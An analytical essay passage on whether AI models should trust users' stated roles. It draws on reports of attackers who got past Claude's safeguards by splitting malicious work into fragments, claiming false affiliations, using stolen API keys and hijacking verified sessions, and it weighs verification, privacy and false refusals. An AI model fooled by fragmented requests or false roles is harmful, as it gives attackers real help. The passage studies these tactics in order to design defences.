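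People's requests may also be more informative than who they appear to be. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the user's apparent intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), and the number of attack techniques correlated only weakly with the overall score (0.27). The strongest marker of high risk was a request for help with lateral movement, which means using one compromised machine to reach others on the same network. The 54 accounts that made such requests averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

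All of those accounts were malicious, so the study doesn't show how well the same signals would separate attackers from defenders, such as a company's own security testers, who also practise lateral movement. But the study does suggest looking at a whole series of requests, and so does the September report's account of an Iranian attacker. Claude refused nine out of ten of this attacker's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker broke the work into fragments.

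In the harassment example, the opening prompt doesn't distinguish the lawyer from the harasser, but later ones might. A lawyer would probably ask about dates, authorship and admissibility. Someone who wanted to join in might ask how to register for the forum or avoid a ban. By then, though, the system may already have supplied the link.

### Weighing the role against the possible harm

A system could also give the role more or less weight depending on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, H the additional harm from helping a malicious user and B the benefit of helping a legitimate one. Helping is worthwhile on average if:

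p × H < (1 − p) × B

Rearranging this gives:

H / B < (1 − p) / p

With the invented numbers, the right-hand side is about 25 for people who state a role and about 900 for people who don't. The system should help both groups if the possible harm is less than 25 times the benefit, and refuse both if it's more than 900 times. Stating a role changes the outcome only between those limits, where the system would refuse people who state one and help people who don't.

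That last result is correct for the numbers in the table, but a system that followed it would penalize honest people for explaining their work, and they would learn to stop. Attackers would also learn to stop claiming a role, and a stated role would no longer predict anything. A developer might do better to accept some errors in the middle range so that users keep describing their work accurately.

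H also includes only the harm the model adds, so it is small for a page the harasser could easily have found without help.

For a virus with pandemic potential, H is so large that a stated profession should hardly matter. Anthropic's safeguards follow roughly this pattern. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models block individual requests for activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do goes through a separate programme for verified users.

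The model's ability also affects H, since a weak model's answer to a dangerous request may do little harm. Anthropic says it launched Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards that restrict many biological questions with both beneficial and harmful uses. It also describes a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic considers incapable of expert-level biology. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided mostly clerical help.

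But someone still has to judge what a request could lead to, and a respectable purpose can influence that judgement. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The safeguards didn't block it because the application focused explicitly on weakening the virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the virus's ability to evade the immune system. The application would therefore be dual-use even if its stated purpose was true.

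### Verifying the user

If an unverified role is poor evidence, a provider could verify it. For example, Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program, which Guru and colleagues describe as a way for defenders to keep using its models for higher-risk work. Verification could reduce false refusals without giving the same help to anyone who types "I am a security analyst".

Verification would have caught some of the impostors. GTG-1002's operators would have had to prove that they worked for the firms they claimed to represent, and the capture-the-flag player would have had to show that the competition was real.

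Other attackers had real qualifications. Anthropic identified two operators in one Chinese espionage group as computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. They could have truthfully described themselves as students. In a separate set of thefts, an attacker claimed to have earned bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If that's true, a record of legitimate security research would have counted in the attacker's favour.

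The people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, and the company doesn't claim they meant any harm. It was concerned about the research itself and, in one case, that a military institute would carry it out. Checking their employment would have confirmed their role but wouldn't have addressed these concerns. Anthropic also cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, a weapons project in which most of the scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could pass an identity check and honestly answer every question about their intentions.

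A system could learn more by verifying permission for a particular task. Security testers normally agree in advance on which systems they may attack. A company could therefore prove that it controls certain web addresses, and the model could then help its testers with those addresses only. Campbell and colleagues similarly describe authorisation in real security work as explicit, auditable and tied to roles. With a check like this, APT31 would have had to show that its American targets had agreed to a test.

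The equivalent for a lawyer looking for exhibits is less clear. A bar association can confirm that somebody is a lawyer, but not that they have a client with a harassment claim. A court file number would help once a case exists, but lawyers often need the evidence before they can decide whether to bring one.

### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Verifying users' roles attaches their names to searches they have good reasons to keep private. A law firm's queries could reveal which case it is preparing, and a researcher's could reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. A provider could reduce the risk by verifying the firm instead of each employee, or by having an outside body confirm that a user is a lawyer without sharing the user's name. The provider could also promise not to store the queries.

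That promise would make abuse harder to find. The platform for virologists in Anthropic's report hid the content of its requests by using a service that retained no data, and its users kept reaching Claude through services of that kind after Anthropic banned the accounts it found. A provider could keep brief records for its highest-risk programme and none for ordinary use, but professionals with the most sensitive work would then have less privacy than ordinary users.

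Verification also favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. To continue the invented example, suppose that a programme verifies 600 of the 995 honest people who state a role and mistakenly admits 2 of the 40 attackers. Only 0.3% of the verified group would be malicious. Among the 433 people who stated a role but weren't verified, the share would rise from 3.9% to 8.8%:

38 / (38 + 395) ≈ 0.088

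The 395 honest people in that group, who might be students, freelancers or independent researchers, would look more suspicious than before the programme existed, though they had done nothing differently. More than 91% of the group would still be legitimate.

A programme can reduce this harm by accepting several kinds of evidence, such as published work, a history of reporting flaws responsibly, or a letter from a competition organiser. Such evidence can mislead, as the attacker with the bug bounties shows, but so can an employer's letter. It matters more that people outside the programme keep the access they already had. If a developer uses verification only to add permissions, the 395 are no worse off in practice. If it also tightens the ordinary rules because professionals now have another route, the 395 lose access while verified professionals keep theirs.

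The objection with the most evidence is that credentials can be stolen. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model on a customer's account, and anyone who copies it can usually do the same. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing malicious requests with the real owners' traffic. It also reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days but failed to get into its target, an unreleased version of Claude.

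Checking documents when someone signs up doesn't prevent this. The same group sent people to fake verification pages that passed their details on to a real service, then took over the verified session after the victims completed the identity check. An account may also be used by people other than the one who registered it. The account used for the orthopoxvirus grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

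Verification can still be worthwhile if the other safeguards stay on. A provider can require a fresh login for the riskiest requests, watch for sudden changes in an account's activity, and withdraw access when something looks wrong. Limiting each account to approved targets would also help, because a key stolen from one company's testers would then be of little use against another company.

A search tool for lawyers couldn't easily set such a limit. Lawyers need to see other people's pages, including those of people who would never agree to the search, so someone using a stolen law-firm account could open the same forum thread as a real lawyer.
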